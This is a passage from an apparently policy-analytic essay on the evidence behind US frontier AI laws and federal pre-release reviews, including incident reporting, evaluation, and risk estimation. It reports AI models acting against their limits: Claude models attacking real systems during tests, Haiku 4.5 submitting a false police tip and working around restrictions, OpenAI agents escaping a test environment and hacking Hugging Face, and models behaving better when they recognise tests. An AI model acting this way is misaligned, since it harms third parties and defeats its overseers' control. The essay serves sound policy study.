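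This is the most defensible of the changes because the EU was responding to new facts. Those facts were about whether companies could comply, not whether high-risk systems hurt people. Legislators learn about compliance problems from lobbyists and standards bodies before a rule takes effect, but they can usually learn whether the systems hurt people only afterward.

### Repeal that ignores the evidence

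None of these rules changed because somebody had measured the harm and found it small. Early rules are evidently not permanent, which weakens one of the main arguments for waiting. But the argument for acting early also depends on legislators dropping the rules that turn out to be unnecessary and keeping the others.

In the earlier two-period calculation, legislators should pass a permanent rule if the chance that the harm is real is above 0.18, and a repealable one if it is above 0.10. Suppose that after the first period they toss a coin to decide whether to repeal the rule. Acting now then gains 1.5 × (100*p* − 10) on average, while waiting for the truth gains 90*p*, so the threshold rises to 0.25. A rule that legislators repeal at random is harder to justify than a permanent one, because they lose half the later benefit when the harm is real.

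This is slightly biased against acting early because it assumes that legislators who ignore evidence about an existing rule would follow evidence about a new one. If they would toss a coin in both cases, the threshold goes back to 0.10 and waiting has no advantage.

These cases are also a skewed sample because they include only rules that changed. Most of the city bans are still in place, and it is hard to tell whether councils have kept them because of the evidence or haven't got round to reviewing them.

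### Expiry dates, reviews and pilots

Legislators can commit themselves to revisiting a rule in several ways. An expiry date ends the rule unless they renew it. A review clause requires a report on the rule by a set date, and a required evaluation specifies what the report must measure. A pilot tries the rule on a small scale or for a short time first.

In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closes state agencies unless the legislature renews them. Most other states copied it within a few years, but about a dozen later suspended or repealed theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and rarely closed anything important.

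Expiry dates have worked better when someone independent could see the facts. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government wider surveillance powers, some of them with expiry dates, and renewed most of them with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of those powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal oversight board with access to the classified files could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The expiry date forced Congress to vote, and the leak and the board's findings gave it reasons to change the law. The power expired in June 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next day.

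Without information about a rule's effects, an expiry date just helps whichever side benefits from inaction, as happened with California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. The federal assault weapons ban is a more awkward example. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit and a required study. The researchers found that any effect on gun violence was probably too small to measure reliably, partly because the ban exempted weapons that people already owned. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004, but renewal lacked the votes regardless of the findings.

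Review clauses are weaker still, because a rule stays in force if legislators ignore the review. In 1996 the EU gave companies that compile databases a new property right, hoping to help the European industry grow. The Commission's first review came out in 2005, years late. It found no proven effect on database production and listed repeal among the options. The publishers who held the right wanted to keep it, and it still exists.

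Pilots have a better record, at least where the result is easy to count. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months in 2006, when polls showed that most residents opposed it. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, the city's voters narrowly chose to bring the charge back, although several neighbouring towns that held their own votes were opposed. Stockholm had two advantages over New Orleans. Its equipment recorded every car that crossed the boundary, and the charge had stopped before the vote, so bringing it back required a decision.

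## How the frontier AI laws passed

Colorado passed a demanding AI law and replaced it with a lighter one before it applied to anyone. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the state later passed a lighter one. New York and Illinois then copied most of California's law. None of the catastrophes described in these bills had happened, so their sponsors relied on laboratory tests, expert warnings and, later, the demonstrated capabilities of the newest models.

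### What Senate Bill 1047 required

Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to:

1. secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down before training it;
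2. write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy;
3. test before release whether the model could cause a critical harm or help someone cause one;
4. hold the model back if there was an unreasonable risk that it would;
5. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
6. report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Most of these rules govern process, but the duty to hold a model back is substantive. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could reach $100 million.

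The evidence for the bill was thin in 2024. In January of that year, OpenAI had asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to work on the steps of making a biological threat. Half used GPT-4 and the internet, and half used the internet alone. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, differences small enough to be due to chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in a similar exercise. Supporters therefore relied on forecasts and expert judgement, above all from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research.

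The bill had broad support even though the evidence behind it was limited. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic took a position in between and asked for changes. Wiener made several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill had enough support to pass, but Newsom vetoed it, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

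### The governor's experts

On the day he vetoed the bill and asked for a more empirical approach, Newsom named three people to help develop one: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of the resulting report, had called for a high standard of evidence five days before the veto. It would be hard to accuse this group of favoring regulation regardless of its drawbacks.

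Their report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". The state would let developers design their own safeguards, because they know the most about their own models, but would require them to disclose what they do. It would also protect whistleblowers and outside researchers and collect incident reports, so that others could check the disclosures. The experts did not endorse any particular bill.

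The evidence had also grown since the veto, as the experts acknowledged. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire biological weapons. Those who used its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial was small, Anthropic ran it, and it measured only written plans. But this kind of comparison had shown almost no difference 16 months earlier.

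### California's second attempt

Wiener already had another bill, Senate Bill 53, which began in January 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. In July he rewrote it around the experts' report. About a week earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have made his effort largely pointless.

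Senate Bill 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to withhold a dangerous model. The July version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September.

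Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with the state's rules. Trade associations opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe Senate Bill 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence for later policy. That fairly describes the law's purpose, though they have a stake in it. Singer was the other lead writer of the experts' report. Cuéllar, who also worked on the 2026 study, has since joined Anthropic, and another of the study's writers now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. They disclose all this, unlike some signatories of the 2024 paper that Casper and colleagues criticised.

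### New York starts strict and ends close to California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, five days before the California experts published their final report. The bill, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to Senate Bill 1047. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

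Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it on the California model. The rewrite dropped the ban on releasing risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law when she signed it, while calling for federal legislation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that the March 2026 amendments also removed coverage of distilled models, which developers train on a stronger model's outputs. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, and developers must report them within 72 hours from January 1, 2027.

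Opponents of the bill had also targeted Bores's run for Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against him. The threat did not stop the bill, but it could discourage other legislators from backing similar ones.

### Illinois adds audits

The evidence changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

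The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were not theoretical and named three examples: the "first AI-inspired mass shooting", an attack on a town's water utility using AI, and Mythos itself (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause about a billion dollars of damage, and very few shootings come near that. The attack on the utility is the kind of harm the law addresses, but the attackers' use of AI doesn't show that they needed it. Mythos is the strongest evidence of the three, even though nobody had been hurt, because it bore directly on what a frontier model could do.

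OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds it very similar to the California and New York laws, except that from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) say neither of the other two states requires this. TechNet, a trade association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

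The objection is reasonable, given what auditors did under New York City's hiring law when nobody told them how to choose their data. But the Illinois auditors have a narrower job than TechNet's wording suggests. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could keep all its promises, pass the audit and still release something risky.

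### Evidence, lighter duties or company support

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
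| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Did not endorse | Supported | Supported |
| Anthropic's position | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Supported | Supported | Supported |

Between the veto and the laws that passed, the evidence got stronger, the proposed duties got lighter and the leading companies became more supportive. All three changes probably helped the laws pass, but their timing suggests that some mattered more than others.

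Mythos cannot explain the California and New York laws, because both governors signed them before anyone outside Anthropic knew about it. Both states had better laboratory evidence than in 2024, but it was still far from measured harm. In all three states, the lighter duties were in place before the governor signed. Sponsors in California and New York first proposed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and got a law only after dropping it. Illinois legislators had the strongest evidence and the easiest vote, and they left the ban out too. If weak evidence had been the main obstacle, one would expect at least one state to have restored the ban once the evidence improved.

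That inference is weaker than it looks because the three states are not independent tests. Illinois wanted to match California and New York, and lawmakers estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the US AI market. Copying an existing text is also quicker than arguing over a new one.

Companies' support depended on the lighter duties. The laws require documents that the leading developers mostly published already, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main rules. Under Senate Bill 1047, the same company might have owed $100 million for a billion-dollar model.

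The companies also had a strategic reason to support state laws, which could lead to one national standard instead of 50 different ones. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". In June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the recent state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would set a national standard, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that it would override so many state AI laws that, as written, it would do more harm than good.

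Still, company support did not always mean lighter duties. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill even though it added audits, a requirement similar to one that Senate Bill 53 had lost less than a year earlier. The evidence from Mythos may have made the difference in Illinois.

### Whether the harms are still hypothetical

Critics often describe the state laws as rules against imaginary dangers. The R Street Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* calls state and local AI rules "fear-based laws and precautionary policies". Howell (2026) argues more mildly in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the risks in the industries that use AI matter as much as those of frontier models, and that developers cannot manage them alone. Howell is right, but that is a reason to regulate both frontier models and the industries that use AI. Illinois has separate rules on AI in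 employment, and Colorado has separate rules on automated decisions.

Singer and colleagues reply that some of the hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This evidence rebuts the critics on hacking, but it does much less to rebut them on biological weapons, where the evidence is still about what people can plan, or on a catastrophe in which developers lose control of a model.

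For those risks, a better reply is that the laws mostly require disclosure. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the tests to find nothing, and a published report of that result would support their view. A cheap disclosure rule that works is worth passing even if the chance of harm is only about 1%, so a critic would have to be very confident that the harm won't happen or argue, more plausibly, that the documents will reveal little.

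People who worry more about AI make the opposite complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them. The laws focus on information, which answers the industry's objection but is also what these advocates dislike.

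The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for defining a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No model on the market had crossed that threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models may be above it by 2030. The revenue threshold would limit how many developers face the main duties, since those models could come from a few dozen companies, many of them too small to qualify. A more serious problem is that the compute threshold can miss capable models. A developer can use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, which may then fall below the line. New York's original bill addressed this, but the amendments removed the provision.

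### Federal action on evidence the public cannot see

According to Bullock, the Trump administration spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, until Mythos changed the discussion. On June 2, 2026 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The order also asked for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

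Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

There was little public evidence for the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the order apparently followed Amazon's account of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" over some security flaws in Fable 5, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company agreed that the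 government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company would treat the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. Although the Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the president, it concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of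 the R Street Institute, which dislikes the state laws, also told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

The June action's speed and reversibility count in its favor. It took effect within weeks of the models becoming a concern and ended after 18 days, so if it was a mistake, it was a fairly short one. But a quick, reversible precaution is valuable mainly because people learn from it, and outsiders learned almost nothing. They can't tell how serious the flaw was, whether other companies' models shared it, or which safeguards satisfied the department. They also can't rule out that a grudge motivated the action, because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year.

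Officials finished the framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described parts of it, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, so the government has no set process for reviewing their release, which would be the hardest to undo because developers cannot recall copies. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

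The administration also reduced the evidence available to the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests models with their developers, used to publish reports on some of its reviews. Officials told it to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well on a benchmark they had seen. Neither reason justifies withholding the definition of a covered model or the legal authority for the reviews. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government replied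 that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. They include the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came after Protect Democracy had narrowed its request in September to four categories of records.

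California also withholds information, since the incident reports that developers file under Senate Bill 53 are not public records. But anyone can read in the law which companies it covers, what they must report and how large the fines are, and a company that thinks the state has misapplied the law can use its text to argue so in court.

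## Collecting evidence on disasters that have not happened

California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier AI laws to prevent catastrophes that no model has yet caused. The absence of such catastrophes is evidence that the danger is small, as critics of the laws argue, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose companies deploy AI systems 1,000 times without a disaster, and each deployment has the same chance *p* of causing one. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they would keep satisfies:

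(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
*p* ≈ 0.003

The record therefore can't exclude a risk of 3 in 1,000 per deployment. At that risk, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 deployments is:

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

After 1,000 deployments without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk per deployment is about 0.3%, though the true risk could be close to zero. Someone who initially considered every level of risk equally likely would now put the chance of a disaster in the next 1,000 deployments at about half. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take 3 million deployments without a disaster. If each new frontier model counts as a single trial, the upper bound after 50 releases without a disaster is still about 6% per release.

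The calculation also assumes that deployments are alike. If 1,000 people safely cross a frozen lake in January, that is weak evidence that the ice will hold in March. Each frontier model can do things its predecessors couldn't, so the older models' record may make it look safer than it is. If its safeguards are better, the record could instead make it look more dangerous than it is.

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because meltdowns are too rare to count. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied "precursors", partial failures that could have led to a meltdown, and estimated how close each one came. The method breaks a disaster into steps that happen often enough to measure. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the barriers around it fail in 1 of every 100 attempts, and nobody intervenes in 1 of every 10 of those failures. The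 risk per task is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000

Confirming that figure directly would take millions of tasks, but researchers could estimate each step from thousands.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is valid only if the steps fail independently. In security tests run before release, several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, while their instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The same mistake removed the barrier and gave the models a reason to go ahead, so these steps were not independent.

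### Trials with beginners

A controlled trial can estimate how much an AI model helps a malicious beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

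Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but the ratio they predicted is within the trial's confidence interval.

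The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. The partial results favoured AI slightly. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and a pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though that interval also includes no gain.

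The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, every model in it was at least six months old. The participants also had little practice using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

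A standing trial would stay up to date longer than a one-off study. During the Covid pandemic, British doctors ran a trial called RECOVERY, which tested several treatments at once against a shared comparison group and added new treatments as they appeared. Within about three months it showed that a cheap steroid saved lives. A laboratory could similarly add each new frontier model to a standing trial without rebuilding the facilities or recruiting a new comparison group each time.

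### Tests of what a model can do

Testing a model directly takes days instead of months, but it gives strong evidence only when the model does its best and still scores poorly. Poor scores become rarer as models improve, and METR has published work whose title warns that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

Evaluators also have little time. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can give the result less weight, but evaluators who rely mostly on a developer's own figures can't catch many of the developer's mistakes.

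Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic said it was not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime, because the model had often remarked that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic did not trust that the model would behave the same way in reality.

Replaying real incidents avoids some of these problems. Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident from its security tests to make the setting look more obviously real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It published the transcript so that other researchers can check that judgement.

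### Outsiders with inside access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

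METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling, and the estimates fall on both sides of it.

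Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from weighing these figures against the rest of the evidence. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second outside reader would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

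According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the overall figure did exceed 2. The public learned that Anthropic was less sure in private only because an outsider read both versions.

An evaluator may have to choose between seeing more and publishing more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. In the longer assessment, METR saw much more but could publish a smaller share of what it saw.

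### Incident reports

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or buying anything, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site had no description.

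Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though the delay was 81 days.

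Nobody was hurt, but the incident is useful evidence about two of the steps in a possible disaster. A model found a gap in its instructions, and the people running the test took weeks to notice. Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents two days after telling the police. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

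State law almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
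4. a frontier model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A false tip in a spam folder doesn't fit any of these. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model that may not meet the law's computing threshold. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state considered even this much more serious event to fall below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois modelled their laws closely on California's, so those laws probably would not have required a report either.

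The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include those that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting in ways its user had not requested. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met even that standard, but OpenAI would have had to consider it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises Senate Bill 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Its definition of an incident does nearly the opposite, because it leaves out an attack that happened and requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

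A broader definition would not have made the Philadelphia report much faster, because California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its security-test incidents by searching its own records, but the reporting duty doesn't require developers to search. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that reports nothing had no incidents or didn't look, the same problem researchers had with New York employers who published no audits. A reporting duty should require developers to search their logs at set intervals and state how much the search covered.

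Aviation offers a model for collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation staff. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA does not regulate aviation, so pilots can admit mistakes to it without telling the agency that licenses them. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to calculate how often failures happen, but they show which kinds occur. An AI version could promise developers similar leniency for harmless incidents they report quickly, and keep full penalties for incidents they hide.

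### Asking experts

Some steps can't be measured, such as the chance that someone who could build a biological weapon would want to, so they have to be forecast. The laboratory trial shows how far off forecasts can be. The experts and forecasters expected 12% of beginners without AI to finish the core tasks, nearly twice the actual figure. They expected 27% of those with AI to finish, but about 5% did.

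Surveys of a company's own staff can be weak evidence of risk. In reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that a survey of how employees used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Employees may also be slow to doubt that their tools make them faster.

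Forecasts are better evidence when they are easy to check. Researchers could ask experts to predict the result of every trial, audit and yearly incident count before it comes out, then publish the errors. If experts keep overestimating how much AI helps beginners, legislators can discount their next estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at judging very rare events, but a bad record is still a good reason to doubt an expert's forecasts.

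### Rules for the next law

The earlier AI laws failed to produce evidence for reasons that legislators can now anticipate. The table lists eight remedies, the failures that suggest each one, and what the frontier laws currently provide.

| Design rule | What went wrong before | The frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator decides who is covered | New York employers exempted themselves from audits | New York registers large developers; in California developers apply the thresholds themselves |
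| One public archive | Employers posted new audits over old ones | Developers publish on their own websites |
| Fixed formats | One auditor used randomly generated scores | California sets no standard for the contents |
| Counts of uses as well as harms | Nobody knows how often police face matches lead to wrongful arrests | Incident reports don't include total use |
| Auditors see real data | Vendors refused to give auditors their records | Only Illinois requires audits, from 2028 |
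| Staff able to check | New York City found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 | California's emergency office receives reports; New York has a new office in its financial regulator |
| Baselines before the rule starts | New Orleans police had not tracked their searches | None required |
| Triggers and review dates fixed in advance | Legislators changed rules without measuring their effects | Developers write their own risk thresholds |

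Thresholds based on computing power and revenue leave less room for argument than the phrase "substantially assist" did in New York City. But outsiders can't see how much computing power a company has used. A state could ask every developer that uses more than a tenth of the legal computing threshold to report how much it has used, so that the regulator also knows which companies fall just below it. In their November 2026 report on putting Senate Bill 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues list choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incoming incident reports.

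A public archive like the one researchers proposed for New York's hiring audits would keep every version of a developer's framework, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's account of what it had changed.

Disclosure formats need more care. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of Senate Bill 53, developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Two developers can therefore comply with documents that nobody can compare. METR's difficulty in reconciling Anthropic's scores with other companies' illustrates the problem. A regulator could specify the details that must accompany any test: the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, how long the testers had and who paid them. Fixing the tests themselves would be a mistake, because models soon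 outgrow them and companies would train for them.

A California incident report must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It doesn't have to include how much the model is used in total, so the state's yearly summaries will be as hard to interpret as its counts of chatbots' crisis referrals.

Reporting total use helps only if the total covers activity in which the incidents could have happened. Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests built by a single outside partner, and most of the transcripts presumably had nothing to do with those tests. Anthropic's first disclosure, in July, followed a review of more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*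 (2026). Four in 141,000 would be one in 35,000. The most useful figure would be the number of tests in which a model had an internet connection it should not have had. If there were 400 of those, the rate would be one in 100. A law should therefore require companies to report use by category, at least separating internal tests from internal work and public use.

Baselines are urgent because New York's main duties start on January 1, 2027. Regulators there could still ask developers to report their incidents and total use for 2026. Anthropic has already shown that a company can search its past records. Comparing people with and without AI is also getting harder. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people assigned to work without AI reported occasionally using it anyway, and in a few years it may be hard to find beginners who have never learned with it.

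### Who does the checking

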